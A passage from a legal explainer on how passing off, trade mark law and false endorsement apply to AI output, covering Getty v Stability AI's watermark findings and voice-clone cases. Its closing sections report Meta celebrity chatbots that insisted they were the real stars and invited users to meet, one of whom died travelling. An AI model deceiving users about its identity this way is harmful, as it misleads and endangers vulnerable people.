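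If the agent says "independent service" at the start, the company has a real chance of winning. The order against Borden left it free to sell plastic lemons, provided that it made clear to the final purchaser that they were not Jif. But a grey line above the chat window may fail to prevent confusion, as Borden's labels did, because someone with a blocked card at a supermarket till is not going to study the page. The phrase "independent service" also leaves unclear whom the service is independent of. "We are not Aldermoor Bank and cannot see your account" would be much better.

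The rest of the conversation can also make a good notice ineffective. When a work gives a misleading impression but also corrects it, the judge considers the whole work and decides whether the correction is enough to prevent a substantial body of readers from being misled. Alan Clark, a politician known for his diaries, won a passing-off claim in 1998 over a newspaper parody of them, although the column named its real author. An agent that announces its independence and then says "I've checked your account" has the same problem. Law Gazette's *Infringement* summarises a registered trade mark case about reconditioned industrial containers, in which a disclaimer printed next to the claimant's marks did not stop users from connecting the whole container with the claimant.

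The Sky firms rewrote their scripts during the period in dispute. Using a method he called rough and ready, the 2006 judge estimated that about 80% of sales involved passing off before the rewriting, about 50% after it, and eventually about 10%. His approach suggests that if an agent usually gives its notice but sometimes omits it, a court might find passing off in some conversations and not in others. The best evidence would be the transcripts, together with the company's written instructions to the agent, which are the closest thing to a sales script. In the Domestic & General case, two of the firms disclosed no call recordings. A company that runs a chat service could less easily explain having no record of what its agent wrote.

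### Compared with a registered mark

A business that has registered its mark does not have to prove goodwill. According to *Passing Off* (2015), an article by the Hong Kong law firm Tanner De Witt, proving goodwill can involve market surveys, advertising budgets and sales figures, and the other side can challenge the surveys. However, registration protects a particular sign for particular goods or services. The firm thinks Reckitt could not have registered its lemon-shaped container, because the shape is an obvious symbol for lemon juice.

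Trade mark registration would also help Aldermoor less than it might expect. The bank's name appeared in the conversation because the customer typed it, and if the agent never repeats it, the bank will struggle to show that the company used its mark. But in a passing off claim, the judge can consider the whole course of dealing. In the High Court case *British Sky Broadcasting Group Plc v Sky Home Services Ltd* (2006), Sky complained even about a company called Subscriber Service Agreements, whose name did not include "Sky", because the name resembled that of Sky Subscriber Services.

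When the imitator uses the claimant's name, claimants usually plead both passing off and registered trade mark infringement. Sky won on both in 2011. Getty Images also pleaded both against Stability AI, but its partial win rested on its registered marks.

### Who cannot sue

A foreign business may be well known in Britain and still have no passing off claim there. PCCW, a Hong Kong group, ran a television service called NOW TV with about 1.2 million subscribers. In 2012 it tried to stop Sky from using the same name for a British service. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Starbucks (HK) Ltd and another v British Sky Broadcasting Group Plc* (2015), many Chinese speakers in Britain knew PCCW's service from living in Hong Kong or watching its programmes free on YouTube. The trial judge accepted that a substantial number of viewers who knew it would probably have taken Sky's service for PCCW's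 or a connected one. PCCW lost because those viewers were not its customers in Britain. The judge reasoned that otherwise hundreds of television channels around the world would have goodwill in Britain because of YouTube.

Parsons's *Custom in the UK is required to sustain a passing off case* (2015) reports the Supreme Court's unanimous view that a claimant needs a business with customers in the jurisdiction. People who use the business only while abroad do not count, although E-TIPS's *UK Supreme Court Dismisses Passing Off Action* (2015) notes that people who book in Britain for a service abroad can count. Courts in other common-law countries disagree about whether reputation alone should be enough, according to William Fry's *No Goodwill Without Customers in the Jurisdiction*. The customer requirement leaves a serious gap for chatbots, because a model can invent a report by a small American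 newspaper for a reader in Leeds, and the newspaper will have no claim in England if it has no customers there.

Professions are slightly better placed to sue than bodies with no local customers. In the 1979 Advocaat case, the House of Lords allowed one maker of the egg-based drink to sue over a product wrongly sold as advocaat, even though other genuine makers shared the name. A private nursing agency might try the same argument against a chatbot that calls itself a registered nurse. It would have to show harm to itself, because Lord Diplock's test, in the digest *Erven Warnink Besloten Vennootschap v J Townend and Sons (Hull) Limited*, requires damage to the business or goodwill "of the trader bringing the action".

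The same requirement prevents the people who were deceived from suing for passing off. The customer who paid £20 to repair her card has no goodwill for the company to damage. She could sue for deceit, but she would have to prove that someone was dishonest.

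## How did an English court test an image model that reproduced a watermark?

Getty Images licenses photographs and illustrations, some under the name iStock. Every picture on its websites carries a watermark, a grey translucent banner with one of those names on it, and only customers who pay for a licence get a clean copy. In 2022, users of the image generator Stable Diffusion noticed the same banner on some of its pictures, although Getty had nothing to do with them. Getty sued Stability AI, the English company behind the software, in January 2023. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith decided the case, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), in the High Court after a trial that June. Many people regard it as the first important UK case on generative AI and intellectual property, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI focus on trade mark infringement*.

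Stability had trained Stable Diffusion on pictures gathered from the web, including some of Getty's that still had the watermark, and both sides' experts agreed that this caused the model to reproduce it. A model trained on the same picture hundreds of times may later reproduce that picture. Stable Diffusion was trained on many different pictures with the same watermark, so it could add the watermark to a new picture, even when the user's prompt did not mention Getty. Getty had agreed to exclude from its case any picture whose prompt contained its names, so Smith considered only watermarks produced by prompts without them.

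Getty abandoned most of its copyright claims shortly before closing speeches, partly because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain. It kept its trade mark claims, which relied on three parts of section 10 of the Trade Marks Act 1994. Section 10(1) applies when a trader uses a sign identical to a registered mark for identical goods or services, and the owner does not have to prove confusion. Section 10(2) requires only similarity, but the owner must show the public is likely to be confused. Section 10(3) protects marks with a reputation against certain other harms, whether or not anyone is confused.

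### Had it happened in Britain?

Getty first had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that each version of the model had put each of its watermarks on at least one picture in the UK. One picture was enough because Stability had not argued that the number was too small to matter. Stability argued instead that Getty could not prove that a real user had generated even one. McMahon could postpone a similar objection from Cohere, but Smith had to answer it because she was deciding after a trial.

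Getty's side had run four kinds of prompt through seven versions of the model. The first kind copied Getty's own captions word for word, including a two-sentence caption about President Obama at a welcoming ceremony for François Hollande. The second used ChatGPT's rewordings of those captions. The third imitated the captions' style but described events that never happened, including a win over Arsenal by an imaginary "Fred Smith of Brittingham Hotspur". The fourth used short prompts, most of which contained the phrase "news photo" or "vector art".

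Each kind of prompt produced watermarks from at least some of the versions released in 2022. About 2,600 attempts on the two later versions, SD XL and version 1.6, produced none. Getty had made four watermarked pictures with those later versions for another part of its case, but the prompts for three of them were Getty's own captions or a rewording of one, and the prompt for the fourth contained Getty's name.

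Stability's expert, Professor Brox, called the experiments a "proof of existence", meaning they showed that the model could produce a watermark. Getty's expert, Professor Farid, agreed that they could not show how likely this was in ordinary use. The experiments probably exaggerated the frequency, because Stability had trained the model on Getty's pictures and Getty used its own captions as prompts. Ms Varty, who chose or wrote most of the prompts, accepted that she was only trying to get watermarks and that ugly or ridiculous pictures would not have put her off.

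Smith therefore asked whether real people type such prompts. Stability produced 10,000 prompts that its users had submitted on three days in 2025. Only one matched a Getty caption for five words or more, and it was "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anyone might write. Getty countered with 470,000 prompts that customers had typed into its own image generator, of which 690, or about 15 in every 10,000, matched its captions. A Getty witness accepted in cross-examination that the comparison showed Stable Diffusion's users behaved differently from Getty's customers. Smith disregarded the copied, reworded and imitated captions.

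The judge kept the short prompts because she had evidence that real people used the phrases "vector art" and "news photo". In August 2022 a Reddit user asked for "vector art" of a factory with carbon-capture equipment and got the iStock watermark. Someone else used "news photo" to make a picture of Donald Trump in jail, though with a version of the model that was not part of the case. Other watermarks came from prompts that were clearly not contrived, such as "photo of two girls hugging". A user who asked for a Japanese temple garden complained that half of the results had something like Getty's grey stamp on them. Stability's staff had noticed the problem before the first release, when one of them estimated that it affected perhaps one in every 20 to 25 architectural pictures.

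Getty could not show that any of these users was in Britain. Smith inferred that at least one British user must have had the same experience, since nobody suggested that the software worked differently in different countries. Stability had also conceded that watermarks from version 1 were "non-trivial" worldwide. Smith drew the same inference for version 2, but only for the Getty watermark. Stability had tried 1,000 real prompts on four versions and got no watermarks, but she gave that experiment very little weight because both experts thought it too small to estimate a probability.

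Getty lost on the two later versions. Smith found that Stability had removed watermarked pictures from its training data before it released SD XL, after staff discussed the watermarks as a reason not to launch. She had seen no report of a watermark from a real user since. Getty argued that the lack of reports meant little because users simply throw spoiled pictures away, and that courts often find confusion without hearing from anyone confused. Smith replied that a judge can form her own view of whether people are likely to be confused, but whether a watermark ever appeared is a historical fact, and she had "not one jot of evidence" that one had.

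Stability held more than 243 million pictures that people had made on its website. These were the best evidence available, but Getty did not press for them after Stability said that transferring them would take 472 hours. Even a sample would have been better evidence than any number of prompts devised by lawyers. The publishers suing Cohere face a similar choice over the records of its free trial.

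### The average consumer

Judges in the UK and the EU decide most questions about registered marks from the perspective of the average consumer, a hypothetical buyer who is reasonably well informed and reasonably careful. The average consumer represents a range of real people, not a single person or a statistical average, as Lord Justice Arnold explained in a 2024 judgment in a dispute between Lidl and Tesco, which Smith followed. A judge can therefore find infringement if a significant proportion of those people would be confused, even if many would not. This threshold is close to the "substantial number" of people in passing off.

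But the average consumer test leaves out careless customers. In 2025 the Court of Appeal corrected a judge who had counted drunk late-night customers among a chicken shop's average consumers. A judge applying this test might have had less sympathy for Borden's shoppers, who ignored the labels.

Smith identified three groups of average consumer according to how they reached the model:

- People who downloaded the code and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and ran the software on their own computers. They needed considerable technical skill.
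- People who sent requests from their own programs to Stability's Developer Platform. They needed some technical skill, but less.
- People who used DreamStudio, a website where anyone could buy credits, type a prompt and press a button marked "Dream".

Many people in the first two groups would know roughly how training works and would recognise a watermark as a by-product. One Reddit user explained to another, "It's essentially trained on the internet." But a significant proportion of DreamStudio's users would have no idea why the watermark was there.

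The parties also disagreed about how closely these people look at the pictures. Getty said that members of the public have a low degree of attention, while Stability said they have the highest, because the purpose of the software is to produce the exact picture they have in mind. Smith found at least a moderate degree of attention for everyone and a high degree for some, such as people making pictures for work.

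Getty proposed a fourth group, people with no technical knowledge who are shown a picture by a friend or colleague. Smith rejected it, partly because Getty had not pleaded it properly and partly because she thought it unrealistic that people would pass on pictures spoiled by a watermark. The few who had shared such pictures did so on forums, to point out how odd they were.

The judge's reasoning is sound for watermarks but would not apply to most impersonation by AI. An invented Guardian article has no visible flaw, and a reader who believes it may well forward it to people who will never see the chatbot's name or any warning beside the text. A newspaper that sues over such an article should plead those recipients as a separate group from the start.

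### How much of the context counts

A judge must consider a sign in the context in which consumers see it, and the parties disagreed about what that context includes. Getty wanted to limit it to what was on the screen with the picture. It relied on a 2024 decision in a case against Google, in which the judge ignored what users had seen earlier in the YouTube app. It also cited an earlier judge's warning about traders who openly sell counterfeits. These traders infringe even though their customers are not deceived, so a disclaimer somewhere else should not excuse the use of a mark.

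Stability wanted to include everything users had read before reaching the picture, including its documentation and terms of service. Smith took this wider view, following a 2012 Court of Appeal decision between Specsavers and Asda. Under that decision, a judge considers all the circumstances likely to operate in the consumer's mind, and she held that this had no time limit. In the Google case, some people would have seen the disputed sign on someone else's phone without seeing the earlier screens, so those screens could not have influenced them.

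This gave Stability limited help. Smith found that people who downloaded the model would read its model card, a short document describing the model and its limits. She thought they would remember the gist of its warning that Stability had not trained the model to produce true representations of people or events. But she found that a significant proportion would not read the licence, a dense document behind an optional link. Stability argued that a careful consumer would have read it, but Smith thought a reasonably careful person could see no risk in skipping it. DreamStudio's users had to accept terms that made them "solely responsible" for what they generated, but she expected them to have skim-read those terms and forgotten the details.

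The judge thought that even a user who remembered every word of the terms would not have felt responsible for a watermark they had not requested, since Stability itself argued that nobody wants one. A chatbot company that relies on a line in its terms about possible errors would face the same difficulty if its model put a newspaper's name on an invented article.

### What users would take the watermark to mean

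Stability had a respectable argument that nobody would read the watermark as a message about where the picture came from. DreamStudio's users saw Stability's name when they logged in and again above the pictures, and they knew that software had just generated them. If Getty had been a partner, users would expect an announcement or a properly drawn logo on the page, not uneven lettering inside the picture with an illegible smear where Getty prints the photographer's name. A watermark would also be a strange way to advertise a partnership, since it exists to make a picture unusable until someone pays.

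Getty answered that people are used to watermarks on photographs, including their children's school photographs, and take them to show who supplied the picture. The generated banner usually appeared where Getty puts its own. A user might conclude that the picture came from Getty, or that Getty had licensed its collection to Stability for training.

Smith accepted Getty's argument but distinguished between groups of users. Those who understood the technology were unlikely to think that Getty had supplied the picture, but a significant proportion would think that Getty had licensed the training. DreamStudio's users might make either mistake. The High Court treated either one, the first about source and the second about sponsorship, as enough. Smith also held that Stability, not the user who typed the prompt, had used the sign in the course of trade, a question that matters for every kind of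 AI output.

Smith had little direct evidence of confusion. The most important piece was a message an American user sent to Getty in October 2022, after finding a prompt that gave an iStock watermark more than half the time. The user asked whether the pictures were legal to use and wrote, "How does Stable Diffusion go about licensing material from you?" When Getty explained that it had no affiliation with Stability, the user replied, "I kind of assumed as much". Stability said this showed the user had never thought there was a connection, but Smith thought the user had been confused enough to write in and ask.

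This is the weakest part of her reasoning. The writer of the message seems at least as likely to be wondering about a connection as assuming one, and that difference can decide a passing off claim. Some of the Reddit users she quoted believed that Stability had taken Getty's pictures without permission, which is the opposite of the mistaken belief in a connection that Getty needed to show.

The judge also relied, as judges may, on her own impression that people would not expect a large company to let others use its pictures and name without permission. Her conclusion therefore did not depend on one message.

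### Four pictures

In an ordinary trade mark case, the judge compares one sign with one mark. Stable Diffusion generates each watermark anew, so one may be clear and the next too blurred to tell whether it shows a word. Before the trial, the court ordered Getty to choose four pictures for the comparison.

| Picture | Who made it | The watermark | Smith's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceships | Getty's side, with version 1.2 and a "vector art" prompt | iStock, repeated across the picture | Identical to the mark |
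| Dreaming | A real user, with an unknown version and a "vector art" prompt | iStock | Identical to the mark |
| Japanese temple garden | A real user, with version 2.1 | Getty Images, with an extra letter so that it seemed to read "imaiges" | Not identical, but highly similar |
| Obama | Getty's side, with version 2.1 and a copied caption | Getty Images, with a stray apostrophe and a missing space | Disregarded, because no real user was shown to write such prompts |

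The fourth picture had by far the best copy of Getty's main mark. Smith said she would have called it identical, since an average consumer would not notice the apostrophe or the missing space. The extra letter in the temple garden picture was too noticeable to ignore.

Getty won under section 10(1) for the iStock watermark on pictures from version 1. In her detailed reasons, Smith based this finding on the spaceships alone, because nobody knew which version had made the dreaming picture, but in her closing summary she relied on both. She also had to decide whether generated pictures were among the goods for which Getty had registered its marks. She held that they were not photographs, but that those in the "vector art" style were "downloadable digital illustrations and graphics", a category listed in an iStock registration from 2008. Stability objected that nobody could have had such software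 in mind in 2008. Smith thought that the pictures were still digital illustrations, even though they were made in a new way.

Getty won under section 10(2) for the iStock watermark produced by version 1 and for its main watermark produced by version 2.1. The judge found both likely to confuse a significant proportion of each group of users. Her findings on version 1 cover only people who used it through Stability's own services. Others had downloaded it from the pages of the university group that developed it, and she held that Stability was not responsible for that release.

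Getty won nothing for its main watermark on version 1, although Smith had found that at least one British user had probably received an image with that watermark. She could not assess a watermark without a particular picture in front of her, and Getty's lawyers had made no submissions at trial about any of the "news photo" pictures. They asked her to consider 17 of them after she circulated her draft judgment, but she refused because it was too late.

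Smith wrote that the number of infringing watermarks British users had received "remains unknowable", and Getty had not tried to estimate it. The judge in Sky's 2006 case had been willing to guess what percentage of telephone sales involved passing off, but he could read the scripts the sellers worked from, and Smith had no comparable evidence. She rejected Getty's claim for additional damages partly because she could not find that the infringements were widespread or had continued after version 2.

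### Reputation

Section 10(3) seems to fit a company whose name turns up on pictures it would never sell. The owner must show that people link the sign with its mark, which Stability did not dispute. It must also show that the use blurs or tarnishes the mark, as in American dilution law, or takes unfair advantage of it. English courts also require a change, or a serious likelihood of a change, in the economic behaviour of the average consumer of the owner's goods. For Getty, that might mean people buying fewer licences. A judge can deduce such a change from what is probable and what is normal in the trade, but must not merely suppose it.

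One clear example had been enough for infringement under the other two provisions, but the claim under this one failed because the scale was unknown. Getty had pleaded that people would use Stable Diffusion to make pictures like Getty's without paying for a licence. Smith pointed out that anyone who succeeded would have another watermarked picture, which is what they had been trying to avoid. At trial Getty argued that the spread of pictures bearing its marks would make the marks less distinctive. Smith had seen only a handful of examples and no evidence of a new one from a real user after March 2023.

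Getty's strongest evidence of damage to its reputation was 19 watermarked pictures in which the singer Miley Cyrus appeared partly undressed. Varty had made them with prompts about awards ceremonies that did not ask for nudity. Smith agreed that a watermark on pornography would be good evidence of damage if it had reached British users by accident, but she had no evidence that it ever had. She counted the lack of complaints against Getty. People may quietly delete a picture spoiled by a watermark, but she expected anyone who typed an innocent prompt and received a pornographic picture with Getty's name on it to complain. She also accepted Stability's answer that people who set out to make pornography would see the watermark as a by-product of their own efforts and not as a sign that Getty approved.

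Getty also complained that distorted pictures under its name would harm its reputation for supplying genuine, high-quality photographs. Newspapers make a similar complaint about invented articles. Smith accepted that the concern was real and that the claim might have succeeded if users had received convincing enough pictures, but she could not tell how often that had happened. A newspaper would have one advantage, because a chatbot spells the newspaper's name correctly. The newspaper would still have to show that readers had changed what they buy, or probably would.

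The claim of unfair advantage failed quickly. Smith found no sign that Stability wanted the watermarks, which it had tried to filter out, and she did not see how the company could profit from pictures that users threw away.

### Passing off and the appeal

Getty said that its passing off claim would succeed or fail with its trade mark claims, and Smith declined to decide it. Stability had raised the difficult objection that users see a watermark only after they have downloaded the model or signed up for the service, and that passing off arguably does not cover a mistake that begins after that choice. This objection would not affect Aldermoor Bank, whose customer makes her mistake before she pays £20. But someone who asks a chatbot for a Guardian article has usually chosen the chatbot already, so a newspaper that relied on passing off might have to answer it. A registered mark avoids the problem,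 because the UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that confusion after a sale can count in a trade mark claim.

On 16 December 2025, in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith refused Stability permission to appeal against her trade mark findings. Two of Stability's three grounds challenged her findings about what had happened in Britain, which she thought the evidence supported. The third, about the average consumer, was that people who see a watermark and discard the picture are not viewing the watermark as consumers view a brand. Smith replied that nobody had given evidence of this, and that a person can understand a watermark both as a bar on using the picture and as a sign of who owns it. Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal for permission.

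She did let Getty appeal on the copyright claim it had lost, about whether a model can be an "infringing copy" of the pictures used to train it. By then Stability had retired every version of the model she had found to infringe and had given the court an undertaking. Getty wanted the order to carry a penal notice, a formal warning of punishment for disobedience, but Smith thought that "unnecessarily inflammatory".

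## Do the tests protect a person's voice, face or manner?

A cloned voice usually comes without a name, unlike the Stable Diffusion pictures in which Getty Images could point to its own, and nobody designs a voice or a face to show where goods come from. Judges in the United States and England have still applied the law of confusion to people. They ask whether the public would think that a person had agreed to promote or approve something. This is called false endorsement, and it differs from the newspapers' complaint about sponsorship mainly in that the supposed sponsor is a person.

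### Sound-alike singers

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted the original singers of 1970s hits to perform them in nineteen television commercials. It failed to get ten of the singers and hired imitators instead. Bette Midler's manager turned the agency down, so it approached Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record of "Do You Want To Dance". The agency had a licence for the song and used neither Midler's name nor her picture. Several people told Midler that the commercial sounded exactly like her.

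In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, Noonan (1988) allowed Midler to go to trial under California's common law, not on the ground of confusion. He held that a seller commits a tort by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. He asked why the agency would have approached Midler, and then coached an imitator, Hedwig, if Midler's voice was of no value to it. He found no unfair competition, because Midler didn't make television commercials and so wasn't competing with Ford. California's statute on names and likenesses didn't apply either, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's and a "likeness" had to be visual.

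Tom Waits added a confusion claim. In 1988 the agency Tracy-Locke made a radio commercial for Frito-Lay's SalsaRio Doritos, modelled on "Step Right Up", a Waits song that parodies salesmen. Waits had often said in public that musicians shouldn't do commercials, and he had flatly refused when the agency's producer once tried to hire him for Diet Coke. Tracy-Locke chose Stephen Carter, who had spent ten years perfecting his Waits imitation. It asked him to tone the imitation down but disliked the result. It also recorded a safer version with another singer, but then recommended Carter's version, which more than 250 radio stations broadcast.

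A jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the California tort, plus $100,000 for false endorsement under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act. Boochever (1992), in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc*, upheld the verdict but cancelled the $100,000 because it compensated Waits twice for the same harm. He held that section 43(a) covers imitations of an entertainer's distinctive voice, since Congress had approved a broad reading of "symbol or device". He also held that Waits could sue a maker of corn chips without competing with it, because a supposed endorser hardly ever competes with the advertiser. In false endorsement cases, American courts adapt their usual factors by treating the person's identity as the mark and measuring its strength by how widely the relevant public recognises the person.

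Frito-Lay said it had copied Waits's style, not his voice. Anyone may copy a style, and the trial judge told the jury that the tort required an imitation good enough to make people familiar with Waits believe he was performing, not just remind them of him. On the false endorsement claim, however, the jury could consider Waits's singing style, songwriting and manner of presentation, which can help to show why listeners wrongly believed he endorsed the product. An AI system that produces a gravelly jazz song about corn chips takes nothing that belongs to Waits. But if the song also has his voice and patter, and a company broadcasts it as an advertisement, the patter is evidence of false endorsement.

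### Endorsement in England

English courts reach a similar result through passing off. A radio company sent potential advertisers a brochure with a photograph of the racing driver Eddie Irvine, altered to show him holding a radio marked "Talk Radio". According to *Eddie Irvine v Talksport*, a note by the law firm Swan Turton, a claimant must have had a significant reputation or goodwill at the time, and a "not insignificant section" of the claimant's market must understand the false message as an endorsement. Mr Justice Laddie found for Irvine in 2002 and assessed a reasonable endorsement fee at £2,000 because the promotion was small. The Court of Appeal raised it to £25,000, according to Swan Turton's *Eddie Irvine's false endorsement damages increased* (2003).

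English law has no general right in one's own image, so the singer Rihanna, whose surname is Fenty, had to rely on passing off when she sued Arcadia, the owner of Topshop. In 2012 Topshop sold a T-shirt with a photograph of Rihanna, licensed by the photographer but not by her. Mr Justice Birss held that selling a T-shirt with a famous face on it is not in itself passing off. Rihanna had to show that shoppers believed she had approved the T-shirt and bought it partly for that reason, not just because they liked the picture. She won because the picture resembled the publicity for her recent album and Topshop had previously advertised its connections with her, including a visit to its main London shop. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2015, though one of the judges thought the case was close to the borderline.

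### Lehrman v. Lovo

Unlike Midler, Waits, Irvine and Rihanna, who were all famous, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are working voice actors in New York. They sued Lovo, a company that sold software that reads text aloud in a voice the customer picks. According to their complaint, a Lovo employee using an anonymous account on the freelance site Fiverr paid Lehrman $1,200 in 2020 for recordings, saying they were only for internal academic research. Lovo's co-founder, also using a screen name, had paid Sage $400 the year before for "test scripts for radio ads". In 2023 the two actors heard a podcast whose artificial narrator sounded just like Lehrman. Lovo was selling his cloned voice as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman".

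Lovo asked the court to dismiss all the claims. Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, took the allegations as true and ruled on them as follows.

| Claim | Result in July 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| False association, Lanham Act section 43(a)(1)(A) | Dismissed | The actors had not shown that their voices worked as marks |
| False advertising, section 43(a)(1)(B) | Dismissed | No false statement of the kind the Act covers, and no loss caused by one |
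| Copyright in Sage's original recording | Survived | Lovo had used part of the recording itself to promote its product |
| Copyright, use of recordings to train the software | Dismissed, with permission to amend | The complaint did not explain what training involved |
| Copyright, the clones' output | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording does not prevent imitation of its sound |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Survived | A cloned voice counts as the person's voice |
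| New York consumer law | Survived | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights that it did not have |
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages limited what Lovo could do with the recordings |
| Fraud and other common-law claims | Dismissed | They repeated the contract claim, or the Civil Rights Law displaced them |

The first row matters most for impersonation. Lovo argued that the Lanham Act can never protect a voice and that these actors were not celebrities. Oetken rejected both arguments. He saw no reason to protect faces but not voices, and accepted that well-known, sought-after voice actors could be recognizable enough to consumers for confusion to be possible.

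The claim failed because a mark has to identify where something comes from, and the actors' clients buy the voice itself. Oetken relied on an older case about a baseball calendar with photographs of Babe Ruth. Ruth's face was famous, but the photographs were part of the calendar's content and did not identify its publisher. He thought a voice reading a script was content in the same way. The actors could have answered by showing that the public had come to treat their voices as the sign of one source, which is called secondary meaning, but they hadn't pleaded it. Because he found no mark, Oetken never considered whether anyone was likely to be confused.

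Oetken also worried about a newcomer who happens to sound like Lehrman. The Lanham Act doesn't require intent, so an actor with rights in a voice might sue anyone born with a similar one. That worry is valid, though the California tort avoids the problem by covering only deliberate imitation. Oetken's distinction between voices as marks and voices as products is weaker, because Waits's voice is also what Waits sells. He answered that a celebrity's persona and product merge. A simpler way to distinguish the cases is that Frito-Lay used an imitation of Waits's voice to recommend something else, while Lovo mostly sold Lehrman's voice as narration. Lovo also used the clones in its own advertisements and tutorials, which is closer to what Frito-Lay did, but there the voice was a sample of the goods.

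The false advertising claim did not require a mark, but Lovo had openly sold the voices as clones. Its promise of "all commercial rights" was a statement about licensing, which courts in New York generally treat as outside the Act's list of misrepresentations (the nature, characteristics, qualities or geographic origin of goods). The same promise supported the claim under New York's consumer law, which has no such list. In that claim, Lovo's subscribers were deceived about whether they could lawfully use the voice, not about whose it was.

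No court will decide soon whether the actors' account is true. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026), filed in the case, records that the company applied for liquidation on 27 May 2026. Oetken then halted the proceedings shortly before a June hearing on another motion to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026).

### Can a voice confuse people who do not recognise it?

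Oetken quoted an earlier New York decision that using a "completely anonymous face" could not amount to false endorsement, because consumers would not infer that a stranger was endorsing anything. The same reasoning applies to voices. A podcast listener who has never heard Lehrman may think that Kyle Snow is a real man, and so wrongly believe the speaker is human. But Lovo hasn't led that listener to believe anything false about Lehrman. A more accurate clone wouldn't change this, so experiments on whether people can tell cloned voices from real ones don't test for false endorsement.

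People can recognise a voice without knowing the speaker's name, just as shoppers who had never heard of Reckitt still took a rival's plastic lemon for Jif. Suppose one actor has voiced an insurer's commercials for ten years. Few viewers could name him, but many would know him as the voice of that insurer. If a clone of his voice began advertising loans, they might assume the insurer was lending money. Because they would be confused about the insurer, it would have a better claim than the actor.

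It also matters whose recognition counts. Friends and colleagues told Lehrman and Sage that the podcast's narrator sounded virtually identical to Lehrman, and the actors filed declarations from people in the industry who agreed. An English judge would measure confusion against the claimant's own public, which for a voice actor is the producers and agencies who hire him. A producer who hears the clone in a cheap advertisement may conclude that Lehrman now works for very little. Waits had evidence of a similar loss from an expert witness, who thought the Doritos commercial would cut his fee by $50,000 to $150,000 if he ever agreed to make a commercial. A voice actor could plausibly prove this sort of harm without being known to the general public, but would need evidence that producers had believed the clone was him.

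Tests based on confusion can't help when a fraudster clones a grandson's voice and phones his grandmother to ask for bail money, even if she is completely deceived. The grandson has no business, so he has no goodwill for passing off to protect, and his voice is not a trademark for anything.

### The German voice of Bruce Willis

A Berlin court has dealt with a cloned voice by asking whom the audience would attribute it to. Manfred Lehmann dubs Bruce Willis's films into German. According to The IPKat's *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims 'Yippee-ki-yay' to AI-voice cloning* (2025), a YouTuber with 190,000 subscribers used an AI imitation of Lehmann's voice to narrate two videos. The videos mocked the German government and ended by sending viewers to the YouTuber's online shop, which sold T-shirts with slogans such as "woke zero". The YouTuber said that his software had offered him the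 voice, he had paid for it, and people would associate it with Willis, not Lehmann.

LG Berlin II (2025) ordered the defendant to pay Lehmann €4,000. The claim rested on the general right of personality, which in German law includes a right to one's own voice, so Lehmann didn't have to show that his voice was a mark. The court treated an AI clone like a human impressionist. It found that a "not inconsiderable part" (nicht unerheblicher Teil) of the audience would assume that the man who dubs Willis had spoken the commentary. Hardly anyone would think it was Willis himself, since Germans know he isn't German and other people dub his films.

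Viewers did not need to know Lehmann's name. The decisive point was that the YouTuber, by choosing a similar voice, had created confusion about attribution ("Zuordnungsverwirrung") that could lead viewers to think Lehmann, the dubbing actor, had agreed to its use. The court's reasoning is close to the English idea of goodwill in an unnamed source, and its threshold resembles the "not insignificant section" in Irvine's case.

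The evidence for that finding was thin. Lehmann submitted comments from under the videos, some of which named him, but commenters are not a fair sample of viewers. The judges also shifted from saying what viewers will assume to saying what they may think, and an English judge would want to know whether the audience assumed a connection or only wondered about one. Still, Lehmann's voice was so familiar that a survey would probably have supported him. A witness who had found him work for years called him the most heavily booked advertising voice in Germany, and the judges used that evidence to set the licence fee at €2,000 a video.

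The court might have had more trouble with an obscure actor, because its finding of interference depended on the audience connecting the voice with someone. It added that European data protection law would lead to the same result, because the YouTuber had neither Lehmann's consent nor an overriding interest. Data protection law could suit unknown voices better, since it covers information relating to an identifiable person, and someone may be identifiable even if the audience doesn't recognise them.

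### Chatbots that insist they are the celebrity

Unlike a recorded commercial, a chatbot can respond to a listener's doubts. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that used the names and likenesses of stars such as Swift, Scarlett Johansson and Anne Hathaway. Users had built many of them with Meta's tools, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two Swift "parodies". Over several weeks of testing, the chatbots often insisted that they were the real people, made sexual advances and invited the tester to meet them. Users had interacted more than 10 million times with the employee's chatbots, which also included invented characters.

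Meta's rules prohibited "direct impersonation". Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the celebrity characters were acceptable as long as Meta had labelled them as parodies, but Reuters found some without a label. Meta deleted about a dozen of the characters shortly before Reuters published its report.

A false endorsement claim by Swift would probably have to rest on users believing that she had approved the character. Most adults who open a character in an AI tool won't believe that Swift is typing, but they might well believe that she had licensed it, because Meta had earlier created an AI persona with Kendall Jenner. A parody label weighs against both beliefs. But a judge would consider the whole exchange, as in Alan Clark's case over the newspaper diary, and a chatbot that answers "yes" when asked whether it is really Swift contradicts its label. In the terms of English law, that answer can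 turn a user who was only wondering whether Swift was involved into one who assumes she was.

Meta could borrow the argument about the Babe Ruth calendar and say that Swift's likeness is the chatbot's content, not a sign of where it came from. That would work better for a character that never claimed to be her. These chatbots made false statements about who was speaking, while the photographs of Ruth did not indicate who had published the calendar.

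The average consumer test would miss the people most at risk. Reuters also reported that a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive problems died after a fall while travelling to New York to meet one of Meta's chatbots, a variant of the Jenner persona that had invited him to visit. A judge who asks what a reasonably careful adult would believe might find no confusion, even though the man had set out to meet a person who did not exist.

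### Rights that need no confusion

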